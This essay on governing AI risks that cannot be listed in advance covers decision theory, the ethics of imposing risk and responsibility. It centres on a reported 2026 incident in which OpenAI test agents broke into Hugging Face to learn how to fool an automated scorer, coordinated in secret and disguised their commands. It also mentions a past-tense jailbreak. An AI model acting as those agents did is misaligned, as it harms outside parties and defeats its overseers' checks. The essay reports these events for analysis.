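# Governing AI risks that cannot be listed in advance: ethics, institutions and responsibility

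## What makes an AI risk new and open-ended?

An open-ended risk is one whose possible outcomes nobody can list in full at the time of the decision. Engineers, insurers and regulators usually decide whether something is safe enough by listing what can go wrong, checking how often it has gone wrong before, and weighing the harm against the benefit. This procedure works badly for general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform many different tasks, because it has a short accident record and repeatedly does things that neither its makers nor its critics had listed. The resulting problems span ethics, the theory of rational choice, regulation, law and the philosophy of blame.

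### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, which gives an AI agent (an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task through many steps) a program with a particular flaw. The agent has to exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI (2026) said in its first account that it had reduced the models' usual refusals of such work to measure the most they could do.

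From 9 to 13 July, AI agents in this test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the exercise. They ran their own code on its servers, collected credentials and moved through several of its internal systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions by the agents. Most failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

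Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company's own AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion, and its staff shut the intruder out and informed law enforcement without knowing whose AI it was. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an alert at OpenAI set off an investigation on 19 July, staff connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from an OpenAI conference talk that its staff learned they were responsible when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that it had already done so.

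The losses were small for such a deep break-in. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the intruders reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test, and some operational records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, but it had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. OpenAI also found that its models had used four accounts on four other services.

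Most of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about an automated scorer so that they could fool it. Hugging Face had concluded that they came to steal the test solutions. Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, describes the agents' reasoning in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. They had already found a general trick for working out any flag, but they assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI says its version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their marks.

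### Known odds, unknown odds and unlisted outcomes

Decision theorists distinguish several situations that people ordinarily call "risk". In a decision under risk, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. For example, someone betting on a fair die knows that each of its six faces has a one-in-six chance. In a decision under uncertainty, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes but not all of their probabilities. A manufacturer fitting a new engine part knows that it may hold, crack or wear out early, but has no record of how often each happens. Under limited awareness, the decision-maker has not thought of, or cannot conceive of, some outcomes or options that matter. A laboratory testing a model might plan for it to pass, fail or look up the answers, but never consider that it might break into another company to learn about the scorer.

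The difference affects whether expected loss, the loss multiplied by its probability, can be calculated. A bet that costs £6 when a die lands on six has an expected loss of £1. The engine manufacturer can repeat the calculation with several guesses at the failure rate, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and see whether the decision changes. Under limited awareness, the laboratory can add a line marked "something else", but it has no identified harm to enter there and little basis for a probability. Decision theorists have built a formal theory of this problem.

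Limited awareness describes a person or an organisation, whereas open-endedness describes the situation they are in. A colleague's remark can correct limited awareness on a given point. Such a remark would have helped at OpenAI, where one team saw in late May that AI agents were communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission, yet the leaders who handled a security problem on 5 July did not grasp the significance of that communication. An open-ended risk is harder to address because nobody has a complete list of the possibilities, and asking more people lengthens the list without completing it.

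Whether the July attack was an unlisted outcome is open to dispute. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that it was in some sense unsurprising, since models had been cheating on tests for years and had recently reached the level of the best human hackers. The same essay rejects attempts to play the incident down. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. Schneier, a security writer, compared it with the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and was "also an experiment that escaped the lab".

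Cotra, however, began the investigation already knowing that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face and still got five large things wrong. About 1,200 AI agents, all meant to work in isolation, had found ways to communicate, and some 700 had joined the attack. Cotra had pictured a few agents acting separately, or one that had spawned helpers. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others, and some disguised the commands they were running. If a specialist who already knew about the attack got the details this wrong, a planner working before the event had little hope of doing better.

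Both views seem right, because they apply to different descriptions of the same event. Plenty of lists included "a model under test attacks an outsider", and that broad description was enough to justify stricter precautions. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. But the description left out who the victim would be, how many AI agents would take part and how much they might take. A planner can therefore guard against an outcome that nobody has described exactly, but will struggle to estimate how much the precautions are worth.

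### Why general-purpose AI keeps lengthening the list

A bridge has one job in one place, and engineers know that bridges fail mainly through overload, metal fatigue, corrosion and rivers washing out their foundations. A drug has a dose and a condition it treats, and a trial can count side effects before the drug goes on sale. These lists of failures and side effects were incomplete at first. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State allowed for wind pushing against the deck but not for the twisting motion that tore it apart in 1940. Engineers now check for that motion, and because bridges change slowly, they have time to add new kinds of failure to the list.

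The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which over 100 experts contributed, contrasts AI with mature safety-critical industries. Those industries often have to meet numerical thresholds for reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. This is partly because the systems have no fixed purpose. One model may draft letters, write software and answer medical questions, so testers would have to anticipate every use before they could anticipate every failure.

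Developers, the organisations that train AI models, also learn what a model can do largely by training it and then observing what it does. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numerical settings towards a mathematical target that captures only part of what the developer wants, and according to Bengio and colleagues, developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge. Forlini reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters after the incident that models are now capable in so many dimensions that one can lose track of any single one. In September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour it had seen in its models over the previous six months.

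Users then find things the developer missed. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense, which takes no technical skill. They also describe an experiment in which researchers retrained models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the others on standard benchmarks. A company that wanted a friendlier assistant could make the same change in good faith and see nothing wrong in its test results.

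AI agents are another source of surprise because they choose their own steps. Models that OpenAI had told to solve ExploitGym tasks attacked Hugging Face, though no one at the company had told them to do so. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves during the attack. Some of the tasks may have no known solution. A system that rarely gives up has a very wide range of possible next steps when given such a task.

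An AI agent's behaviour can also depend on the other systems around it. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an AI agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's servers, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Testing the agent alone might never have revealed this. Systems can also share risks without exchanging messages. When many hospitals, banks and schools build on the same few models, a single fault can reach all of them at once.

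Many AI risks are not open-ended. Criminals use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images of people without their consent. Chatbots invent facts, and coding tools write faulty code. Bengio and colleagues treat harms of this kind as well documented, although there is little systematic data on how common or severe the criminal uses are. In the terms above, decisions about these risks are decisions under uncertainty, because people know the possible outcomes but lack good numbers on them. Better incident counts would help a great deal.

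Outcomes also move from one group to the other. An AI agent attacking a stranger during a test is now a known hazard that developers can prepare for, though OpenAI warns that future incidents "may not resemble this one". The lists also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", meaning AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In August OpenAI took the July attack as a warning that present capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since staff at both companies managed to stop the AI agents, but the February judgement looked dated within six months.

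### From the developer to the bystander

A chain of actors usually connects the training of a model to the harm it causes. The developer trains the model. A deployer uses it in a product or in its own operations, often after adapting it. A user gives it a task. An affected third party is anyone the result harms who took no part in this. If a software company builds a medical assistant on another company's model and a doctor relies on its bad advice, the patient is the third party, and the developer, deployer and doctor each know only part of what went wrong.

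The Hugging Face incident involved unusually few parties. OpenAI trained the models, ran them in its own operations and gave them their task, so it was developer, deployer and user at once, and Hugging Face was the main third party. In most cases, responsibility will be spread across more parties. Bengio and colleagues cite this spread as one reason existing liability law may fit AI poorly, and they note that companies have weaker incentives to prevent harms that fall on outsiders.

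### Four meanings of "responsible"

The question of which of these actors is responsible can have up to four different meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) separates the senses of "responsible" in a way that suits AI cases, and *What's my role?* (2024) traces the scheme to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

- An actor may have caused the harm, or been one salient cause among several. OpenAI's decision to run the test was a cause of the break-in, and so, less prominently, were the flaws in Hugging Face's software.
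- An actor may be blameworthy for it. This depends on what the actor knew, or should have known, and could have done. OpenAI has said that, with hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, which bears on the question without settling it.
- An actor may owe compensation. This is liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm.
- An actor may have had a duty to prevent the harm, usually because of a role. A company that runs attack software has a duty to keep it away from strangers, and a company that stores other people's data has a duty to secure it.

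Someone can be responsible in one sense but not in another. A parent may have to pay for a window their child broke, even if the parent is not to blame, and a safety engineer may have a duty to prevent accidents that never happen. The two works differ on how these senses are connected. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats causing a harm as necessary for both blame and legal liability, while *What's my role?* allows that someone can be vicariously responsible for another's conduct without any causal contribution. The second view seems closer to legal practice, since employers may have to pay for their employees' mistakes.

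According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, AI systems can cause harm and have tasks, but they cannot bear moral or legal duties. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports an experiment on advice for bail decisions. Participants assigned tasks and obligations more to humans than to AI systems, but assigned causation, blame and liability to both to a similar degree. People may therefore blame an AI system even though it cannot bear duties or pay compensation.

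### The difficulties that follow

One of the three difficulties this creates is how to judge an open-ended risk. When OpenAI had to decide whether to run its test, it had no complete list of possible outcomes and almost no record of earlier cases to consult. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the attack one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

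Another question is who should govern such risks. OpenAI chose the test and its safeguards, and Hugging Face, which bore much of the harm, had no say in either. Legislators have since responded with bills, but people still disagree about how much of that choice should stay with developers.

The remaining difficulty is deciding who is responsible for the harm. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, observes that the law would be clear if a person had hacked the company, but that nobody can yet say who is liable when an AI agent does so without human instruction.

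## Why do standard ethical theories struggle to say when a risk may be imposed on others?

Moral philosophers mostly discuss actions whose results they know, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, or breaking a promise to help a stranger. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that theories built on such cases do not extend to actions that only might cause harm. Driving a car and testing an AI model are both actions of this kind.

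Hansson rejects as "grossly misleading" the usual reply that moral philosophers settle how good or bad each outcome is and decision theorists then combine those values with the probabilities. On that view, the badness of a 50% chance of death follows by arithmetic from the badness of death. But people have moral opinions about risky acts as well as about outcomes, and Hansson sees no reason why the opinions about outcomes should always be more reliable.

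The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), an entry by the same philosopher, illustrates the problem with two bricks. One person on a high building throws a brick at somebody below. Another throws a brick off the building without checking whether anybody is there. Suppose the aimed throw is difficult and the street is busy, so each brick has a one in ten chance of killing someone. Most people would still call the aimed throw attempted murder and the unaimed one reckless. Adding intentions and violated rights to the description of the outcomes still leaves out the wrong of taking the risk, because the reckless thrower acted badly even if the brick hits nobody.

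The Hugging Face incident is closer to the unaimed brick. Nobody at OpenAI picked a victim, so the moral questions are whether the company checked carefully enough before it ran the test and how much danger to strangers it was entitled to accept.

### Judging by results or by odds

Utilitarians judge an action by the total good and harm it does. When the result is uncertain, they can judge the action by what happened or by what was likely to happen.

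Judging an act by its actual outcome gives odd verdicts. In Hansson's example, an engineer must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy transport crosses it. Without the work, there is a 50% chance that the bridge will fall. The engineer does nothing, and the bridge holds. On this view the engineer acted rightly, which few people would accept. The view also can't guide the decision, since the engineer can't know which choice is right until the transport has crossed. By the same standard, a company that ran OpenAI's test with the same precautions and got lucky would have done nothing wrong.

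The established alternative is to maximise expected utility. The decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this rule on two choices, assuming that every death counts equally. The last column below also assumes that the hundred people's risks are independent.

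| Option | Expected deaths | Chance that nobody dies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die | 0.0005 | 99.999% |
| One person faces a 0.9 chance of death | 0.9 | 10% |
| A hundred people each face a 0.01 chance of death | 1 | about 37% |

In the choice between one possible death and fifty, the option that might kill fifty people is a hundred times less likely to kill anyone. Expected utility favours that option because it has half the expected deaths. The encyclopedia treats the opposite preference, for avoiding the larger disaster, as a common and reasonable kind of caution. But anyone with that preference must hold that fifty deaths together are more than a hundred times as bad as one. That could be true if the fifty were most of a village, and a utilitarian can count the extra loss. Without some such reason,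 the preference is hard to defend.

In the other choice, expected utility favours exposing one person to a 0.9 chance of death, since that means 0.9 expected deaths rather than 1. Many people would find this unfair to the individual, but spreading the risk also gives a better chance that nobody dies, so the example doesn't isolate fairness. Another case from Hansson comes closer to separating the two. A factory has a serious gas leak. The managers can send in the only competent repairer, who has a 0.9 chance of dying, or they can release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.001 chance each, which means ten expected deaths. Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker might still refuse to send the repairer. That is much harder to accept when it means ten expected deaths rather than 0.9, so fairness to the individual seems to have some weight, but not unlimited weight. It would also matter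 a great deal whether the repairer volunteered, which the calculation leaves out.

The most common defence of expected utility is that it gives the best results in the long run. Suppose a region can expect 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Over so many journeys, chance evens out, so a government that makes belts optional can be fairly sure that about 100 more people will die each year. Hansson accepts this argument for road safety, and for rarer events if a government applies the same rule to a large group of decisions. The argument fails for an event such as a nuclear war, which no number of other decisions could average out. It therefore covers everyday chatbot errors but not an AI catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity.

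Another objection is that expected utility calculations ignore who gains and who loses. Hansson describes a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden outweigh its total health risks. The neighbours bear all the health risk and get only a small share of the money, but the total is the same however the country divides the gains. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, raises a similar worry about AI companies. It argues that many people involved in AI development lean towards maximising total wellbeing and might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Whatever AI staff believe, expected utility can justify almost any risk to people now alive if the possible benefit is large enough.

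None of this refutes utilitarianism itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a utilitarian could drop expected utility and choose, for example, the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule has the opposite fault of ignoring probabilities even when people know them.

### How slight a chance violates a right?

Other philosophers start from rights or duties and hold that nobody may do certain things to a person, however much others would gain. In 1974 the political philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a risk of such a harm can be if imposing it is still to violate the person's rights.

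The strictest way to extend rights to risks is to forbid any action that raises the probability of violating a right. If Anna has a right that Ben not kill her, then Ben may not do anything that raises the chance of his killing her. But this would forbid Ben, and everyone else, to drive in the town where Anna lives. Hansson concludes that such an extension of rights "would make human society impossible".

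Rights theorists have trouble justifying any probability below which a risk may be imposed, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone. Nozick pointed out that they regard stealing even "a penny or a pin" as a violation. Since they set no minimum size for certain harms, he argued, they have no principled basis for setting a minimum probability for uncertain ones. Hansson concedes that a small chance of a large harm is not the same as a small harm, but still thinks that any threshold would have to come from outside a theory of rights. Theories based on duties have the same problem, because deciding which risks a duty forbids requires the kind of weighing of probabilities and benefits that the duty was meant to override.

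Thresholds also have practical faults. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for ignoring a lethal risk are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and treats these figures as a record of what people accept, which may differ from what they ought to accept. Researchers often can't check whether a risk is below the threshold. Population studies reliably detect only increases of about 10% or more in how often a disease occurs, so if one person in ten dies of it anyway, an added risk of 1 in 100 can go unnoticed. Small risks also add up, so someone exposed to a thousand separate risks of 1 in 100,000 has about a 1 in 100 chance of dying from one of them.

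For AI, the available estimates are much higher than these limits. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a 272-participant Delphi study, a survey in which experts can revise their answers in later rounds. Even assuming that companies and governments had adopted cost-effective safeguards, participants put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for five of 24 risks and above 5% for all 24. Many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. However, these figures are expert judgements, and they matched those of forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten. If the true figure could as easily be 1%, a 10% threshold does little to show whether the risk is tolerable.

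### What everyone could agree to

Contract theorists look for rules that everyone affected could accept. Applied literally, this requirement gives each person a veto. Anna could stop Ben from driving through her town, and Ben could stop Anna from heating her house with coal because the smoke reaches him. Hansson describes the result as a society of stalemates.

Most contract theorists therefore ask what people would agree to under special conditions. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would hold, or even how likely each position was. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi, writing earlier, assumed that they would know the odds. If a fifth of the population were migrant workers, each chooser would assume a 20% chance of being one. Harsanyi's choosers would then pick the society with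 the highest expected utility, which raises the same problems as the cases of the repairer and the fifty deaths.

Neither version helps much with a particular risk. Hansson objects that philosophers never agreed on which rule the choosers would follow. If all the choosers apply the same rule for decisions under uncertainty, the answer comes from that rule, and the idea of a contract adds little.

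T. M. Scanlon's version, known as contractualism, looks for principles that no one could reasonably reject, whereas Rawls looked for principles everyone would agree to, according to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Contractualism considers each person's objection separately, so many people's small objections cannot be added together. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the example of killing a man called Bob to spare ten million people some slight discomfort. A utilitarian might have to approve if enough people would be spared, but a contractualist compares Bob's death with one person's discomfort and concludes that Bob's objection is far stronger.

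This works well when everyone knows that Bob will die. When people know only that somebody might, contractualists disagree about which objection to consider.

### Objecting beforehand or afterwards

Some people live under a flight path but never fly. In Endörfer's version of this case, ten million of them each have a one in a million lifetime chance of severe injury from a falling piece of aircraft. About ten will be hurt, including Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm while tilling his field.

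Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects beforehand. Each person on the ground faces only a one in a million risk, so their complaint is weaker than a traveller's complaint about losing air travel altogether, and they conclude that flying is permissible. Ex post contractualists consider the loss that someone will actually suffer. Somebody will almost certainly lose an arm or worse, even though nobody can say in advance who, and that person has a stronger complaint than someone who misses a holiday. Unless something else reduces the victim's loss, this view forbids air travel.

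Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualists face a problem whether people judge a rule by their prospects or by what will actually happen to them. If people judge by their prospects, and the rule's risks and benefits fall evenly, then the best rule for each person is roughly the one with the greatest expected benefit for everyone. Contractualists then end up adding together different people's gains and losses, which they set out to avoid. If people knew their own fate in advance, the unlucky person would reject almost any rule that lets others take risks. For example, someone who knew they would die if a new bridge were built would not agree to building it for their fellow citizens' benefit.

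Compensation might rescue the ex post view. If the airlines pay Jeb enough to make up for his injury, his objection weakens and flying can go ahead. Endörfer argues that the ex ante view handles compensation badly. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. The airlines could promise that sum to each person who is hurt, or they could give everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance and nothing later. Both schemes are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand, so someone who is neutral about risk has no reason to object to the advance payment, and should prefer it if the airlines raise it to a dollar. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb after his injury that his 50 cents or dollar had settled the matter.

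Defenders of the ex ante view can answer that people also owe Jeb help, whether or not anyone wronged him. Endörfer replies that if this help is as generous as the $500,000, the ex post view would permit flying too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage. If the help is only a ride to the hospital, the ex ante view is still callous.

They can also answer that most people dislike risk and would prefer the promise of a large payment if they are injured. Endörfer replies that a big enough advance payment, such as $10,000 each, would change their minds. These figures create a difficulty for contractualism in general. Paying $10,000 to ten million people costs $100 billion, while paying $500,000 to ten injured people costs $5 million. Endörfer argues that the larger total gives contractualists no reason to reject advance payments, provided that enough people share the bill that none of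 them pays much. Most people would think the extra $99.995 billion is a very good reason to reject them, which is evidence for Fried's view that numbers have to count somewhere.

Several philosophers have proposed intermediate views. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harm people suffer and the risks they live under. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that a complaint should be reduced only when the harm depends on real chance, not when people merely lack information. If a vaccine is certain to kill the one person with a hidden allergy, that person's complaint keeps its full strength even though nobody knows who they are. By the same reasoning, if an AI model already has a flaw that is bound to hurt someone, the developer's ignorance of the flaw would not weaken that person's complaint.

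People also differ in how much risk they are willing to run. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects that two leading contractualist approaches overlook this, so some people could reasonably reject the approaches' risk thresholds even if most of their neighbours would accept them. Scharding proposes adjusting contractualism to individual risk preferences. This seems right in principle, since a cautious person is not making a mistake. But it needs some limit on how much the most cautious people can demand, or they will have the same veto that made actual consent unworkable.

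### A right that yields to a fair exchange

Fried concludes that philosophers cannot avoid trading one person's risk against other people's benefits. Almost everything useful that people do puts someone else in a little danger, so more freedom to act for some people means more expected harm for others. Any rule that permits ordinary life must therefore let small benefits to many outweigh a risk of serious harm to one. Fried accepts that a theory may forbid some risks outright and weigh benefits only within those limits, but doubts that contractualists have found limits that would work for everyday activities.

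Hansson tries to preserve individual rights. He starts from the premise that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, unless something overrides it. He then uses a series of draft rules to work towards an account of when that right is overridden.

The simplest rule allows a risk whenever the benefits outweigh it. The Swedish factory meets this rule, although its neighbours bear the risk. Requiring the benefits to the exposed person to outweigh the risk is too strict. Anna gains nothing when a stranger drives past her house, so under this rule she could stop all the traffic. But Anna and the stranger both gain from an arrangement that lets each of them drive, even though each endangers the other. Hansson extends this to exchanges of different risks. One person may live near a factory whose product they never use, while buying goods from a distant factory that endangers somebody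 else. A risk could then be acceptable if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

This is still too weak, because it would permit a society with a protected upper class and a lower class that does all the dangerous work, as long as the lower class was slightly better off than outside society. Hansson therefore adds that the system must be equitable. In the final version, people may expose someone to a risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking" from which that person benefits.

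Under Hansson's rule, a factory owner who exposes a neighbour to a risk must show why exposing that particular person is acceptable, whereas expected utility requires the owner to show only that the total benefits exceed the total risks. That seems an improvement, although Hansson calls the rule preliminary and leaves open what makes a system of risk-taking "equitable". The rule also still needs probabilities, because judging whether the system benefits the neighbour means weighing the neighbour's own risks and benefits.

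### People who live alongside AI

Drivers can usually expect something in return for the risk other drivers impose on them, because they drive too, but people exposed to risks from AI often can't. If an AI agent breaks into a clinic's computers, a patient there may lose private records without ever having used AI. The patient can't impose a similar risk on the developer or move to a society without AI, so staying doesn't show that the patient agrees to bear the risk.

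Hansson's rule does not necessarily prohibit AI, since people exposed to its risks may benefit from it in other ways. The same patient might one day take a medicine that researchers found with AI. Someone would still have to show that such benefits exceed the risks for people in the patient's position, and that those people get a fair share of the benefits.

The answer also depends on how much is counted as part of the "system". A person who loses from AI may gain from modern technology as a whole, and a developer could make nearly any risk look acceptable by defining the system broadly enough. Hansson notices a version of this problem in expected utility. The priority given to protecting workers from radiation may depend on whether officials group it with other radiation issues or with other workplace hazards.

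According to the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the people most vulnerable to a risk are often not those responsible for preventing it, in aviation, medicines and nuclear power as well as in AI. But those other industries have established mechanisms that put pressure on the responsible parties. Comparable mechanisms for AI are still new or do not exist, so vulnerable people have little recourse. An AI developer would therefore find it harder than an airline to argue that its risks belong to an equitable system.

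The philosopher Yunmeng Cai, whom Endörfer quotes, holds that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available at a lower risk. On this principle, Hugging Face had a good objection in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's current monitoring would have raised the alarm in time, and nothing suggests that it would have made the test less informative. Hugging Face's whole business depends on AI, so it probably gains more from the AI industry than most companies do. That helps the developer's case in one way, but on Cai's principle the objection holds however much Hugging Face gains overall.

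In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) start from the relationship between the people involved, defining an ethical risk as the possibility that someone connected with an AI system will fail in a responsibility towards someone else. A person is at ethical risk if they depend on another's decisions about the system and such a failure could harm or wrong them. For each risk, Douglas and colleagues ask who decides, who benefits and who is exposed. A developer who decides and benefits while others are exposed has less reason to be careful.

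Douglas and colleagues apply this to AI-designed attachments for surgical robots and to self-driving taxis. Passengers, pedestrians and other drivers all depend on the taxi developer's decisions, but the passengers chose to ride and the developer answers to them. Pedestrians and other drivers made no such choice, and apart from traffic laws and campaigning for a ban, they have no means of limiting what the developer does on their roads. Douglas and colleagues call this domination, a term from political theory for power over others that no effective and commonly known rules constrain. Even a careful developer with a perfect safety record would wrong pedestrians by dominating them if nothing obliged it to be careful.

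This captures something that the calculations miss. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's precautions without knowing that the test was taking place. Douglas and colleagues say, less convincingly, that the developer's ethical responsibilities, such as a duty to reduce the risk and to answer for it, keep dependence from turning into domination. Laws can prevent this, but a developer is free to ignore a duty that nobody can enforce, and by Douglas and colleagues' own definition that is still domination.

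An ethical theory must also identify who owes the exposed person such a duty. Thoma observes in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that self-driving cars, automated traders and robot nurses already make decisions that risk severe harm, although they cannot bear moral responsibility. A right not to be put at risk must therefore be a right against the people who build or deploy these systems.

### When nobody can supply a probability

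All of this becomes harder when there is no probability to work with, as when OpenAI decided to run its test.

A utilitarian in that position needs either a rough guess at the probabilities or a rule that works without them. One such rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but this requires knowing the worst outcome, and with an open-ended risk the worst may be something nobody has thought of. Rawls's choosers have the same problem because they need a list of the positions they might end up in, and Harsanyi's choosers need both the list and the odds.

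Both the ex ante and ex post versions of contractualism need facts that are missing when AI risks cannot be listed in advance. The ex ante view needs a prospect of harm to weigh against the benefits, and the ex post view needs good grounds for thinking that somebody will be hurt. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. This is easy to show for ten million people under a flight path but very hard to show for a new kind of AI test.

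Even so, people can make some judgements without figures. Cai's principle requires only a comparison, and people can often see that one way of running a test is safer than another without knowing how dangerous either is. But the principle has no stopping point, since a developer can nearly always add another safeguard by giving up some of the benefit. The account from Douglas and colleagues also works without odds, because people can see who decides and who is exposed. But a developer could answer fully to regulators and the public and still run a test that is too dangerous, so the account needs a standard for how much risk even an accountable developer may impose.

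Rights theorists could stop trying to set a probability of harm above which imposing a risk is forbidden, and instead specify what conduct is forbidden. Most people judge the unaimed brick this way, holding that whoever throws it has a duty to look first, whatever the odds that someone is below. To apply this approach to AI, rights theorists would have to say which checks are enough. That is harder than in the brick case, because a person on a roof can check the whole pavement in a few seconds, while a laboratory can test a model for months and still not know what else it should have checked.

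## How can anyone choose well when some outcomes have not been thought of?

A laboratory that doesn't know what else it should check still has to decide whether to run its test. Decision theorists usually set out such a choice as a table. Each row is an option, each column is a state (a way the world might turn out, outside the decision-maker's control), and each cell gives the outcome of that option in that state.

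*Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) gives the example of a conservationist who cares only about weeds and pests and wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The conservationist can release a moth that may eat the cactus, or keep uprooting it by hand.

| Option | The moth would eat the cactus | The moth would not eat it |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Cactus eradicated | Cactus thrives, resources wasted |
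| Keep uprooting by hand | Cactus thrives | Cactus thrives |

Suppose the conservationist is 90% confident that the moth would eat the cactus. Using invented values, let eradication be worth 100, a thriving cactus 0, and a thriving cactus with wasted resources −20. Releasing the moth then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88, compared with 0 for uprooting by hand, so releasing the moth looks clearly better.

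But the table has no column for the moth eating native plants and becoming a pest itself. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so the two listed columns share the full 100% and the missing outcome in effect gets zero. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people can check their preferences for contradictions, but normally can't check whether they have overlooked something.

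The example comes from a real release in Australia in the 1920s, which succeeded in eradicating the cactus. Other imported predators did not work out. For example, Australians released cane toads in 1935 to eat beetles, but the toads became pests themselves. The conservationist may also have missed a row, such as the option of using a targeted chemical, which might have killed the cactus at less risk to everything else.

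Steele and Stefánsson count both missing concepts and simple oversights as limited awareness. Early industrialists had no concept of a global greenhouse effect, whereas the conservationist knows what a pest is but didn't think of it. The two failures might deserve very different amounts of blame, but both leave the decision table incomplete in the same way.

### How the list grows

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two kinds of awareness growth, expansion and refinement, using the example of a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat. The tenant has considered that the rent might rise, stay the same or fall, but then realises that the landlord might sell. This is expansion, because the new possibility is incompatible with all the existing ones. Later the tenant realises that interest rates might go up, which would make a mortgage harder to pay. This is refinement, because each existing possibility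 splits into more specific ones, such as "the rent rises and so do interest rates".

The same discovery can refine the list of outcomes or expand it, depending on what the person had assumed. Discovering that the moth could become a pest refines the list if the conservationist's outcome "cactus eradicated" left open what else the moth might eat. It expands the list if the conservationist had taken for granted that the moth was harmless.

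In these terms, the Hugging Face incident was a refinement for people who had already considered an attack on an outsider, and an expansion for those who had not.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Someone who thinks of a new possibility needs to give it a probability and adjust the others. Bayesian updating, the standard method for ordinary learning, deals with the opposite case. When evidence rules out some possibilities, the method divides their probability among the rest in proportion to the probabilities those already had.

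Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose running Bayesian updating backwards. When someone adds a new possibility to the list, they lower the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose someone gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, then thinks of a third and gives it a probability of 0.1. The first two now have probabilities of 0.54 and 0.36, which add up to the remaining 0.9 and are still in a ratio of 3 to 2. If evidence later rules out the third outcome, ordinary Bayesian updating restores the original 0.6 and 0.4.

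If the new possibility has probability δ, the rule changes each old probability *p* to (1 − δ)*p*, but it doesn't supply δ. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) quote Karni and Vierø's acknowledgement that their theory does not predict the probability of the new events, and also mention an experiment whose results fit the rule.
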